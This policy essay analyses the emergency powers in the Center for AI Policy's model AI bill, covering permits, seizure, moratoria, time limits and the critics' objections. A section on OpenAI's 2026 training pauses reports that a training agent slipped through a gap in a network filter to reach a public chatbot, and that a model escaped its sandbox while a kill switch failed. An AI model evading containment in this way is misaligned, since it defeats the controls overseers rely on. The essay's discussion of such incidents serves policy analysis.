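# Emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act

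## The bill and its emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy organization that worked on catastrophic risks from AI, wrote the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) as a model bill, a complete draft statute that it hoped a legislator would introduce. The bill would require developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, to obtain federal permits for their work. It would also let the government halt that work in an emergency and take AI systems and hardware from their owners.

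The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced the bill on 9 April 2024. Its *Release* (2024) lists emergency powers as one of six key provisions, along with a new federal agency, definitions, AI hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and whistleblower protection. In the release, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk, and that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency." The draft seems to have circulated a little earlier, because CAIP's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page offering the bill to congressional offices, is dated 11 March 2024. The page matches the bill to one part of an action plan by the company Gladstone AI.

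No member of Congress appears to have sponsored the bill. In mid-2024 Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and the bill's best-known critic, noted in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that it had no sponsor, and none of CAIP's later accounts of its own record names one. In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a revised model bill, the Responsible AI Act (RAIA), which keeps a set of emergency powers. Soon afterwards the group ran out of money. Kraus announced in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that it was closing after two years of work. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member's account, counts 406 meetings with congressional staff in that time and attributes the closure partly to CAIP's own hiring mistakes and partly to funders' reluctance to pay for advocacy. In late November 2026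 the Center for AI Policy's homepage still offered two small services, a training network for young advocates and free confidential review of draft legislation. The organization keeps its legal status as a lobbying nonprofit and would like a donor to revive it.

Two published commentaries on the RAAIA discuss its emergency powers in some detail. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* and broadly approved of it, while Chilson wrote an article attacking it. Neither prints the emergency section in full, so the descriptions of the provisions below rely on their accounts. Mowshowitz mostly paraphrases and says he is not a legal expert. Chilson quotes more of the language on enforcement.

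### The permit system underneath

The emergency powers add to a licensing system, and some of them only suspend parts of it. The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (FAISA), led by an Administrator whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. According to Mowshowitz, nobody in a senior post at the agency may own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years.

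FAISA would sort AI systems into four tiers based on "major security risks," the bill's term for the dangers that justify its controls. The tier definitions give bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents as examples. A system is initially classed as low-concern, with no duties for its developer, if its final training run used fewer than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Other systems are medium-concern unless they meet the test for a higher tier. The developer of a medium-concern system must register a training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scores 80 percent on any of the benchmarks the bill specifies, it becomes high-concern, and the developer must report the result and stop training. A system is high-concern if it has a capability that could pose a major security risk or is at or very near the frontier of development. The bill does not define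 the fourth tier, extremely high concern, but calls for a definition within twelve months of passage and deployment rules within thirty.

A high-concern system needs four permits. The hardware permit covers one specific collection of machines, and the training permit covers one specific system. A third permit covers possession of one set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The deployment permit covers a final version of the model and a stated body of users, and a substantial change to either requires a new application. A randomly selected panel of three human officials, called "AI Judges", has 60 days to decide each application. A developer who loses can go to an appeal board and then to the courts. A grandfather clause covers existing systems, and developers of specialized tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, can use a fast-track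 form of less than two pages.

The ordinary system can already stop individual projects. The 80 percent rule stops a training run without an emergency declaration, and Chilson reports that FAISA could halt research on a permitted model that "proves too competent." But the emergency powers can apply to every developer at once, and they include the use of physical force.

### Where the powers sit and what sets them off

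Mowshowitz reads the emergency powers as being in section 16, but the bill's own cross-reference places them in section 11, which by his account covers permit appeals. The cross-reference is in section 6, which governs how FAISA makes rules. As Mowshowitz quotes it, paragraph (h) of that section provides that nothing in the section limits "the emergency powers granted by Section 11." He passes over the paragraph with the words "Yes, yes, ignore." The drafters probably renumbered the bill and missed the reference, and a court would most likely overlook the error. But paragraph (h) is meant to keep the procedural limits on rulemaking from applying to emergency orders, and a company fighting an order could argue that the paragraph as written protects the wrong section.

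The main trigger is a declaration by the President. Mowshowitz paraphrases the ground for it as an AI-related national security risk, which is looser than the only part of section 16 he quotes, "an imminent major security risk." A national security risk could develop slowly, such as a rival country's steady gains in AI, while an imminent major security risk suggests something close to happening, of the kind the tier definitions describe. The quoted words come from a catch-all clause at the end of the list of powers, and his account does not make clear whether the same test governs the declaration.

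The bill also has a second, lower trigger. Chilson reports that the Administrator can shut down the entire frontier AI industry for a limited time "on his own authority," with no declaration. Mowshowitz does not mention this power. CAIP's reply to Chilson confirms that the power exists, because CAIP disputes its duration but not its breadth.

The Administrator seems able to order a temporary halt without the President, and the halt can cover everyone. According to Chilson, seizing and destroying things requires a presidential declaration first. The President's role may be little more than making that declaration, however. Mowshowitz writes that it "allows the President" to use the listed powers, but the clause he quotes leaves it to the Administrator to judge which further measures are necessary, and Chilson also says the Administrator carries out the seizures.

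### What an emergency order may do

Mowshowitz lists seven powers that a declared emergency grants. The mildest is suspending permits issued under the ordinary system. If a deployment permit is suspended, the developer must withdraw the model from users but can keep it. Suspending a training permit halts a run in progress. Suspending a permit for model weights goes further, because the developer loses the right to possess the trained model.

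Suspension affects only permit holders. The next power listed, to stop actions related to frontier AI, has no such limit as written and would cover a developer who never applied for a permit.

The government may also require safety precautions. These might resemble the measures FAISA can demand under the permit rules, which include outside audits, penetration testing (in which hired experts try to break into a system), caps on computing power, and watermarks on a model's output. In an emergency the government could presumably impose them at once, without waiting for an application to come before a panel.

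The bill's emergency powers also include seizing model weights and limiting access to hardware. Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it, and anyone with access to the weight files can copy them, so an effective seizure has to account for every copy. Limiting access to hardware can deprive a training run or a deployed system of computing power without touching the model. The bill's monitoring provisions would make both powers easier to use. Chilson describes a registry of all high-performance AI hardware, in which even the sale or gift of a single covered chip requires a form. Officials could use such a registry to locate the hardware.

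A general moratorium is the broadest of the named powers because it stops frontier AI work everywhere, including at companies under no suspicion. Suspension or seizure would be enough if officials could trace the danger to one laboratory. A moratorium makes more sense when officials cannot tell which system is the source, or when the danger lies in a technique that several developers share.

The last item is a catch-all that allows any further step "consistent with this statutory scheme that the Administrator deems necessary" to avert an imminent major security risk. This wording sets two limits. The action must fit the scheme of the act, so the clause would not obviously support censoring news coverage of an AI accident, for example. The action must also address a risk that is both major and imminent. The word "deems" weakens the second limit because it makes the Administrator's own judgment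 of necessity the test, and a court reviewing the action would have to decide how closely to examine that judgment.

Chilson writes that once the President declares an AI emergency, the Administrator can "seize and destroy hardware and ..." That phrase is his own, not a quotation from the bill, and Mowshowitz mentions seizing weights and limiting hardware but not destroying anything. CAIP's response to Chilson's hostile article gives his claim some indirect support. In a letter, CAIP disputed his claims about weather forecasting, open-source projects and the length of the emergency powers, but did not contest the claim about destruction. CAIP would have had good reason to correct that too if it were wrong, though a short letter to an editor cannot answer everything.

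### Guards, federal officers and prison

Chilson quotes the bill on enforcement. Guards may enforce the orders by "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" and by "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment." For example, officers could remove engineers from a data center and run it themselves. FAISA would not need a large force of its own because, according to Chilson, it can conscript the FBI and federal Marshals and direct other federal law enforcement officers. He also describes powers to subpoena witnesses, compel testimony, conduct raids and demand evidence. He says these extend to "proactive" investigations, so they do not seem to depend on an emergency.

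The bill also enforces emergency orders through criminal law. Under section 15(b), as Mowshowitz reads it, a person commits a felony by ignoring an emergency order and failing to take the steps within their power to comply. The sentence is 10 to 25 years. An engineer who does everything possible but cannot shut down a system because it has spread beyond the company's servers has not committed the offense. Mowshowitz thinks the penalty is probably about right, since the government would have to prove knowing defiance.

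The same felony band covers training a system after FAISA has rejected the permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, and lying on an application. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit is only a misdemeanor, which carries a sentence of six months to a year. The bill therefore treats defying an emergency order as one of its most serious offenses, well above operating without seeking a permit. Chilson reports that the bill also makes it a crime for agency employees to refuse "willfully and intentionally" to perform their duties under the act. On its face, this would apply to a FAISA officer who refused to carry out a seizure.

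### Two months, six months or a year

Sources give three different figures for how long these powers last. Chilson says the Administrator can use them alone for six months. Green-Lowe (2024) replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* on 8 July that Chilson had inflated the figure and that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval." Mowshowitz reports that an emergency declared by the President can last up to a year, and that anything longer requires Congress.

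The one-year period applies to the President's declaration, and none of the three sources disputes this. They disagree about the time limit on the Administrator's own order. The clause that sets this limit would settle the question, but none of them quotes it.

The figures would all be consistent if the Administrator's order can last two months on its own and up to six with the President's approval. Chilson would then have given the maximum and left out the condition. Green-Lowe's wording fits this reading, since he says what happens *without* approval but not how long an approved order lasts. It also fits a bill that never mentions six months. Green-Lowe is the more reliable source on whether the Administrator can keep the industry shut for six months without the President's approval, because his organization wrote the bill and he made a specific claim in a public letter when any reader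 could check it against the text. He also had an interest in making the power look small, so two months is the more likely figure but not certain.

### A halt, date by date

Suppose that on 1 March a developer tells FAISA that a model in training has copied itself onto outside servers. Nobody knows whether other companies' models can do the same. The Administrator, acting alone, orders every frontier developer to stop training that day. The table shows what would happen to the order under three possible responses from the President, and marks where the accounts differ.

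| Date | President declines or stays silent | President approves the halt by 1 May | President declares an emergency on 11 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March (day 0) | Halt begins | Halt begins | Halt begins |
| 11 March (day 10) | Halt continues | Halt continues | Seizure, guards and a general moratorium become available; the one-year limit starts to run |
| 1 May (day 61) | Halt lapses (Green-Lowe) or continues (Chilson) | Halt continues | Emergency continues |
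| 1 September (day 184) | Halt ends on Chilson's account as well | Halt ends, if six months is the ceiling for an approved order | Emergency continues |
| 11 March of the next year (day 375) | No halt in force | No halt in force, on the same assumption | Emergency ends unless Congress extends it |

According to Green-Lowe, silence and refusal have the same effect in the first column. A President who thinks the halt is a mistake can let it lapse on 1 May, but neither Green-Lowe nor the two outside readers mention a way to cancel it sooner. When it lapses, developers with valid permits can start training again, though FAISA keeps its ordinary powers over each of them. Approval, in the second column, apparently only extends the halt, and developers stay idle but keep their weights and machines. Officers can enter the buildings only in the third column. Defying an order may be punishable by prison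 in all three cases from the first day, because Mowshowitz reports that defying an emergency order is a felony and doesn't distinguish the Administrator's orders from those made under a declaration.

The President could act later than 11 March. If the two limits run one after the other, a declaration on 30 April, just before the Administrator's order lapses, would keep the industry closed until 30 April of the following year, a total of fourteen months without a vote in Congress. Using Chilson's figure of six months for the Administrator's order instead of two, the total would be eighteen months.

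Whether the Administrator may issue a new order when the old one lapses could matter more than the choice between two months and six, but neither Green-Lowe nor the two outside readers address it. If the bill allows a new order on the same facts, the two-month limit would do little to restrain the Administrator. If it requires new facts, or forbids a second order without the President's approval, the Administrator's power to act alone is a stopgap that gives the President two months to decide.

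## The case for a power to halt AI, and the Gladstone AI report

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wants the government to be able to halt frontier AI because it believes the technology could cause irreversible disasters. *Model Legislation* (2025), a web page introducing CAIP's revised bill, describes risks that could kill millions of people or bring down civilization. Terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. AI might also upset the international order badly enough to start an all-out war, or escape human oversight and take control of the world's physical and economic resources. CAIP calls its proposals "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance, though it admits that they went well beyond what Congress was discussing in mid-2025. The page concerns the revised bill, but the RAAIA's tier definitions name similar dangers.

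### Incentives and speed

Green-Lowe based his call for rapid intervention on the weak incentives of private companies, and said that leading developers had acknowledged the problem. He did not explain why the incentives fall short, but Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons in a discussion of how AI companies protect their systems. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its AI. If a foreign adversary hid a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage. Both reasons also apply to halting a training run. The developer pays for the delay while its rivals keep working, and other people get most of the benefit if the halt prevents a disaster.

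This is a good argument for some kind of regulation, but it does not by itself justify emergency powers. The RAAIA has other ways of changing a developer's incentives, including permits, strict civil liability and mandatory insurance. The case for emergency powers also depends on speed. A permit panel has 60 days to decide, and a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for millions of deaths. In the bill's severability clause, which tells courts what to do if part of the act is unconstitutional, the drafters warn that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm.

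When CAIP released the 2025 bill, it said "We're not trying to stop AI progress" and described its aim as "meaningful human control." A general moratorium would stop progress while it lasted, so on CAIP's account it has to be temporary.

### Mowshowitz's dilemma

Mowshowitz supports the emergency powers with some reluctance. He strongly agrees with most of the bill's core ideas, such as monitoring large training runs and punishing people who knowingly defy the rules, but is less confident about these powers. He writes that he hates states of emergency and knows that governments invent them. He accepts the powers because he cannot think of a better alternative, and asks readers to suggest one.

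Mowshowitz argues that if the President decides an AI system poses an imminent threat to national security or human survival, the President either can order the project to shut down for now or cannot. He calls the second option "rather insane," and asks whether the President is supposed to wait for Congress to pass a law. If the President can order a shutdown, the remaining question is whether a statute should provide for it. Mowshowitz thinks the government already has the power in practice, and he dislikes emergency rule even more "when you do it anyway and call it something else." He relies on elections for democratic control.

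The dilemma makes a strong case for a narrow power. If the President should not have to stand by in the situation described, some official must be able to halt an AI project quickly. But an order to one company to stop one project would be enough, and the RAAIA goes much further.

The same argument could be made for halting the whole industry, if no order to a single company would remove the danger. But it is less absurd for the President to lack the power to halt an industry than to lack the power to halt one project. A general moratorium would be far more disruptive, most of the companies it stopped might pose no danger, and laboratories in other countries could carry on. A supporter would have to show that such an emergency is plausible and that a halt in the United States would help.

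The catch-all clause, which permits any further step the Administrator deems necessary, fits poorly with the second half of the dilemma. A statute is better than improvisation because it settles in advance what officials may do, and an open-ended clause lets them improvise again to some extent. The best defense of the clause comes from Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request and doubted that any framework could adapt to the "huge unknowns" of AI safety without powers broad enough to risk overreach. That argument supports leaving the list of actions open, but not letting the Administrator decide what is necessary. Congress could keep the clause and give courts a stricter test to apply.

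The dilemma also does not settle the time limits, since "for now" could mean two months or a year. Mowshowitz argues that Congress cannot respond to an imminent threat in time, which suggests that an order should last about as long as Congress needs to act. That would make a few months easier to defend than a year, although Mowshowitz doubts that Congress can keep up with AI at all.

The Administrator's power to halt the industry without a declaration needs a separate defense, because Mowshowitz's argument is about the President, and voters can punish an Administrator only by punishing the President who appointed them. The need for speed might justify a short order while the President considers the matter, but that does not follow from the dilemma.

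### The Gladstone report

A month before CAIP announced its bill, a report for the US State Department proposed emergency powers over AI. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the department commissioned it in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that was then about a year old and specialized in advising the government on AI safety. TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) says it cost $250,000. Gladstone released the report on 11 March 2024. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, which broke the story, quotes the report's warning that AI could, in the worst case, become an "extinction-level threat to the human species."

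Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) state on the first page of *Defense in Depth* that their views are not those of the State Department or the US government, so the department's commissioning of the plan does not make it official policy. They spent thirteen months on it and spoke to more than two hundred people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, AI safety groups and contacts inside the frontier laboratories. Egan adds in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the interviewees included top executives at AI companies and experts on weapons of mass destruction.

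Interviews of this kind are evidence of what well-placed people worry about, but not of how likely a disaster is. Harris and colleagues call the timescale and degree of the risk "highly uncertain" and concede that some of their recommendations may be flawed. David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats."

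Harris and colleagues make the incentive argument at more length than Green-Lowe. They argue that competition pushes the laboratories to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. Weak security could let someone steal an advanced system and use it against the United States, and the laboratories themselves take seriously the possibility that they will lose control of what they build. The action plan has five "lines of effort." The executive branch would first impose interim safeguards over one to three years while the government prepared for incidents and funded safety research. Line of Effort 4 would then put permanent safeguards into law, and the fifth would extend them to other countries through a treaty regime and an international agency.

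Line of Effort 4 asks Congress to do two things, one of which is to create a regulatory agency that can make rules and license AI development and deployment. To show how strict the agency's rules might be, Harris and colleagues use what they call a breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a state-of-the-art system from scratch. Their example regime aims to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions, to give officials time to prepare.

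The other is to create a system of criminal and civil liability, and the emergency powers come under this heading. Harris and colleagues suggest that the law might define emergency powers for "dangerous and fast-moving" incidents involving AI, where the damage to national security could be irreversible. The executive summary gives no more detail, but the full 284-page report may.

| | Gladstone's executive summary | RAAIA |
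|---|---|---|
| Agency | Frontier AI Systems Administration, with powers to make rules and issue licenses | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with similar powers |
| Trigger | A dangerous, fast-moving incident that could do irreversible harm to national security | An AI-related national security risk for the President's declaration; a lower trigger for the Administrator |
| Decision-maker | Not named | The President, or the Administrator alone for a shorter time |
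| Scope | Not specified | Suspensions, seizure, limits on hardware, a general moratorium and a catch-all |
| Safeguards | None specified for emergency powers | Time limits, with Congress deciding on any extension beyond a year |

The proposals differ most clearly in what triggers the power. Gladstone's wording requires an incident, which suggests that something has already gone wrong, and the potential harm must be irreversible. The RAAIA requires only a risk, so officials could act on a worrying test result before anything had happened. That helps if an incident would move too fast to stop, but it also makes a mistaken halt more likely.

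Gladstone's plan also includes preparations that would make emergency powers easier to use well. Line of Effort 2 calls for a framework of warning signs for AI incidents and for contingency plans based on specific scenarios. An official deciding whether to halt the industry could then check the evidence against these. Mowshowitz describes nothing equivalent in the RAAIA. One commenter on his article also complained that the bill has no plan for diplomacy, which Gladstone covers in its fifth line of effort.

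### What connects the two documents

On a web page dated 11 March 2024, the day Gladstone released its report, CAIP itself wrote that its model legislation "corresponds to" the report's Line of Effort 4. It praised Gladstone for consulting more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI laboratories, and said it was proud to be "working alongside" the firm. It also said it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the report, but did not identify any it rejected. CAIP's page of 9 April has much the same introduction but leaves out the passages about Gladstone.

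These statements show that CAIP knew the plan and saw its bill as a version of one part of it. If the date on the first page is right, CAIP probably knew of the plan before the public did. Neither organization has said whether CAIP drafted from Gladstone's text, whether Gladstone took ideas from CAIP, or which of them came up with the agency's name. The similarities don't settle this, because either group could have borrowed from the other, or both from someone else. But the two organizations describe themselves as working alongside each other, so their agreement on emergency powers adds less support than it would if they had reached it separately.

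### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to halt some of its own work partly test the incentive argument. On 7 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required.

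Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI cited both Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the pause to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

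The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls the company adopted after the pause ended on 1 October, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) also reports the ban.

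The pauses show that a company will sometimes stop without the government making it. OpenAI twice halted valuable work, to its own disadvantage, with no emergency statute in force. Green-Lowe claimed only that companies lack the incentives to address the risk *fully*, and OpenAI's own statements partly support him. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI described its pause as hurting its competitive position and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its rivals, but that interest comes from the pressure Green-Lowe was describing.

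OpenAI prefers a different remedy from CAIP's. It has said it will build voluntary standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support," and seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop. During the September pause, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company can support all of these measures and still oppose giving an Administrator the power to shut down the industry.

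The September escape also shows that willingness to stop is not enough. In August OpenAI described new network controls meant to prevent one compromised component from opening a path to the internet. About a month later an agent got out through a gap in one filter. The failure was more one of engineering than of incentives, and a government inspector might have missed the gap too. But the escape weakens the argument that outsiders can leave containment to a company that takes the problem seriously.

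Both episodes involved the sort of event that supporters of emergency powers worry about, but with much less harm, and neither required a general moratorium. Reaching a public chatbot falls well short of an imminent major security risk. Astra's possible hacking ability comes closer to the bill's examples, but OpenAI had already slowed the project, and an order to that one company would have covered the known danger.

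An official would have needed to hear about the problem first, and OpenAI decided what to disclose and when. The RAAIA's permit rules deal with this more directly than its emergency powers do. Among other things, the bill would have officials score a training application on the developer's plan for halting a run that behaves unexpectedly and notifying the government.

The emergency powers would matter more if a developer refused to stop or could not. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. By November, OpenAI had a central system that could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If such a system failed during a more dangerous escape, officials could order a cloud provider to cut off the machines under the RAAIA's power to limit access to hardware.

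## The objections and the replies to them

### "Dictatorial" powers

Chilson mainly objects that the RAAIA gives one official too much power. In Reason he called the emergency powers "dictatorial," and in a social media post that Mowshowitz quoted, he called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career.

The seizures and raids on Chilson's list are more worrying together than separately. A government agency that wants to shut down a business usually needs the cooperation of people it does not control, such as a prosecutor in another department or a police force with its own chain of command. The Administrator, by his account, would not need it, and FAISA's own staff could be prosecuted for refusing to help.

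Chilson also objects that FAISA would be funded by the fines and fees it collects. He thinks this would tempt the agency to levy more and would limit Congress's control of its budget. In an emergency, Congress could find it harder to end a halt by withholding money. But FAISA could also lose income during a long general moratorium, because it would depend partly on permit fees.

Green-Lowe called the article "deeply misleading" in his published letter and answered three of its points. He said that the bill explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather forecasting models, though the fast-track form for such systems is a light burden, not quite an exemption. Chilson had complained that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe replied that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, which doesn't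 settle whether they must track users. His third point concerned the dispute over how long the powers last.

In the letter, Green-Lowe defended the emergency powers as "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies" but did not answer most of Chilson's objections to them. He did not mention seizure, the destruction of property, the removal of people from buildings, or the use of federal officers. He also did not reply to the complaints about raids, funding and court review.

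The power to send officers to enforce a halt is easy enough to defend, because a developer who ignores the order will keep training until someone turns off the machines. Destroying model weights is harder to justify because, unlike seizure, it cannot be reversed if the alarm proves false. Officials might want to delete a model if they feared that the seized copy could be stolen or that the model could escape. But once they had the weights, they would usually have time to ask a judge first, and the bill could require that without delaying the halt.

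### Congress, the courts and the fine print

Critics also attacked several clauses outside the emergency section. Chilson called section 6, on rulemaking, an attempt to "route around any potential checks from Congress or the courts." Most of that section concerns FAISA's ordinary rules, such as the thresholds for needing a permit.

The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law, lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by joint resolution and delays major rules for 60 days before they take effect. One clause of the bill would let the Administrator skip the delay by finding that a rule must start at once to reduce or contain a major security risk. Chilson wrote that the bill exempts the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act, but that is an overstatement, because the clause expressly preserves Congress's power to disapprove the rule. The President can already waive the delay by executive order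 in an emergency or for national security, and the bill would mainly give that power to the Administrator. Mowshowitz thought this reasonable, and understood that a court could still review the finding of risk.

The next clause, which covers reissuing rules that Congress has cancelled, is much worse. An agency normally may not reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form. Under the RAAIA, a new rule would count as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress cancelled a rule requiring permits for training runs above 10^24 operations, the Administrator could reissue it with a threshold of 8 × 10^23, which is 20 percent lower and would cover more developers than the version Congress rejected. The Administrator could also waive the 60-day wait, so the new rule would bind developers immediately while Congress started on another joint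 resolution, which would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Mowshowitz conceded that Chilson had "a strong point" here. He called the 20 percent test "clearly shenanigans" and said the drafters should remove it. He suggested instead requiring agencies to flag any rule that might resemble a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly send it back.

Section 6 also limits the courts. If FAISA makes a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a judge could weaken or set aside the rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded their authority. This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A company relying on the first ground would have to prove safety to this higher standard for a technology that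 is poorly understood. Mowshowitz's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at the clause. He softened after Google's Gemini model predicted that courts would respect it, though a chatbot's opinion is weak evidence on a point of law. Chilson adds that the bill contains a one-way ratchet, which lets the Administrator tighten rules freely but makes it difficult to "weaken or loosen" them.

None of these provisions directly governs an emergency order, but they could affect one, because a rule that widens the definition of frontier AI would also widen the set of companies that a later order could reach. A general moratorium resembles a rule more than an order to a single company does, because it applies to a whole industry's future conduct. A developer might therefore argue that Congress can cancel it under the Congressional Review Act. The paragraph protecting emergency powers from section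 6 was presumably meant to prevent such arguments.

Two other clauses could directly affect an emergency order. One responds to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court has struck down sweeping agency actions that Congress had not clearly authorized. It states that Congress intends to delegate broad authority and that courts should interpret the whole act broadly. This would add little support for a general moratorium, since the bill already names that power. It would matter more for an action under the emergency catch-all, where an Administrator would be claiming a power Congress had not listed.

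The severability clause also drew an objection. Under the clause, if a court finds part of the act unconstitutional, the rest stays in force except where that would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks. The court should also amend the unconstitutional part, rather than strike it, to reduce those risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution." Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, paraphrased this as a claim that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution."

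Mittelsteadt's reading is unfair to the text, which expressly keeps the courts within the Constitution. Mowshowitz went further and called the clause good law. He compared it to the 2012 Affordable Care Act case, in which the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy health insurance as a tax. He argued that if the Court had decided the requirement was not a tax, it would have been sensible for Congress to have authorized the judges to make it one.

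He admitted that he might be misunderstanding the law, and his defense is weakest on this point. Courts sometimes read a statute narrowly to save it, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to rewrite statutes, since writing them is Congress's job. If a judge held that the government could not seize weights without a hearing, applying the clause would mean adding a hearing to the act. Many judges would decline to do that and would strike down the seizure power instead.

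Neither Chilson nor Mowshowitz describes a special standard for reviewing an emergency order. Courts would presumably apply the ordinary one and ask whether the order was arbitrary, went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. How much this protects a company depends on how closely judges are willing to examine a claim of national security.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Mowshowitz was supportive but worried about favoritism in the ordinary permit system. FAISA would score applicants partly on their reputation, and he thought this could lead it to deny Elon Musk a permit. An emergency order could hurt a disfavored company much faster. Critics in 2024 had no close precedent to cite, but in 2026 the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) used a security power against the AI developer Anthropic during a policy dispute.

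The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to drop them. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defense contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

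Hegseth then issued his formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to go to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had failed to give it a hearing first, and had acted arbitrarily and outside the statute. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Lin also noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days before he labeled it a threat.

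The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in the case, explains that much depended on the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to actions that sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive, so a company's actions alone could make it a risk. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor could now qualify merely by enforcing contract terms that the department considers too restrictive.

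That ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

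The episode supports Chilson's fear about vague security powers. The D.C. Circuit read a law about sabotage broadly enough to cover an open disagreement over contract terms. The RAAIA's trigger for a presidential declaration seems at least as open to a broad reading. If a court read it that way, a President might present a developer's refusal to cooperate as a risk in itself.

A lawsuit could also take too long to help a company. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The California court took 171 days to reach summary judgment and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, so an Administrator's order that lapsed after two months would have ended long before either decision. A company would need a court to suspend the order during the case. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to do that, and the court refused within a month. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC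 v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict. A judge facing a declared AI emergency would probably be at least as cautious.

Lin's ruling on the lack of a hearing offers some protection against abuse. She found that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping the hearing. Officials could show urgency in a real AI emergency, so requiring them to do so would not prevent a justified halt, but it would make an invented emergency harder to defend.

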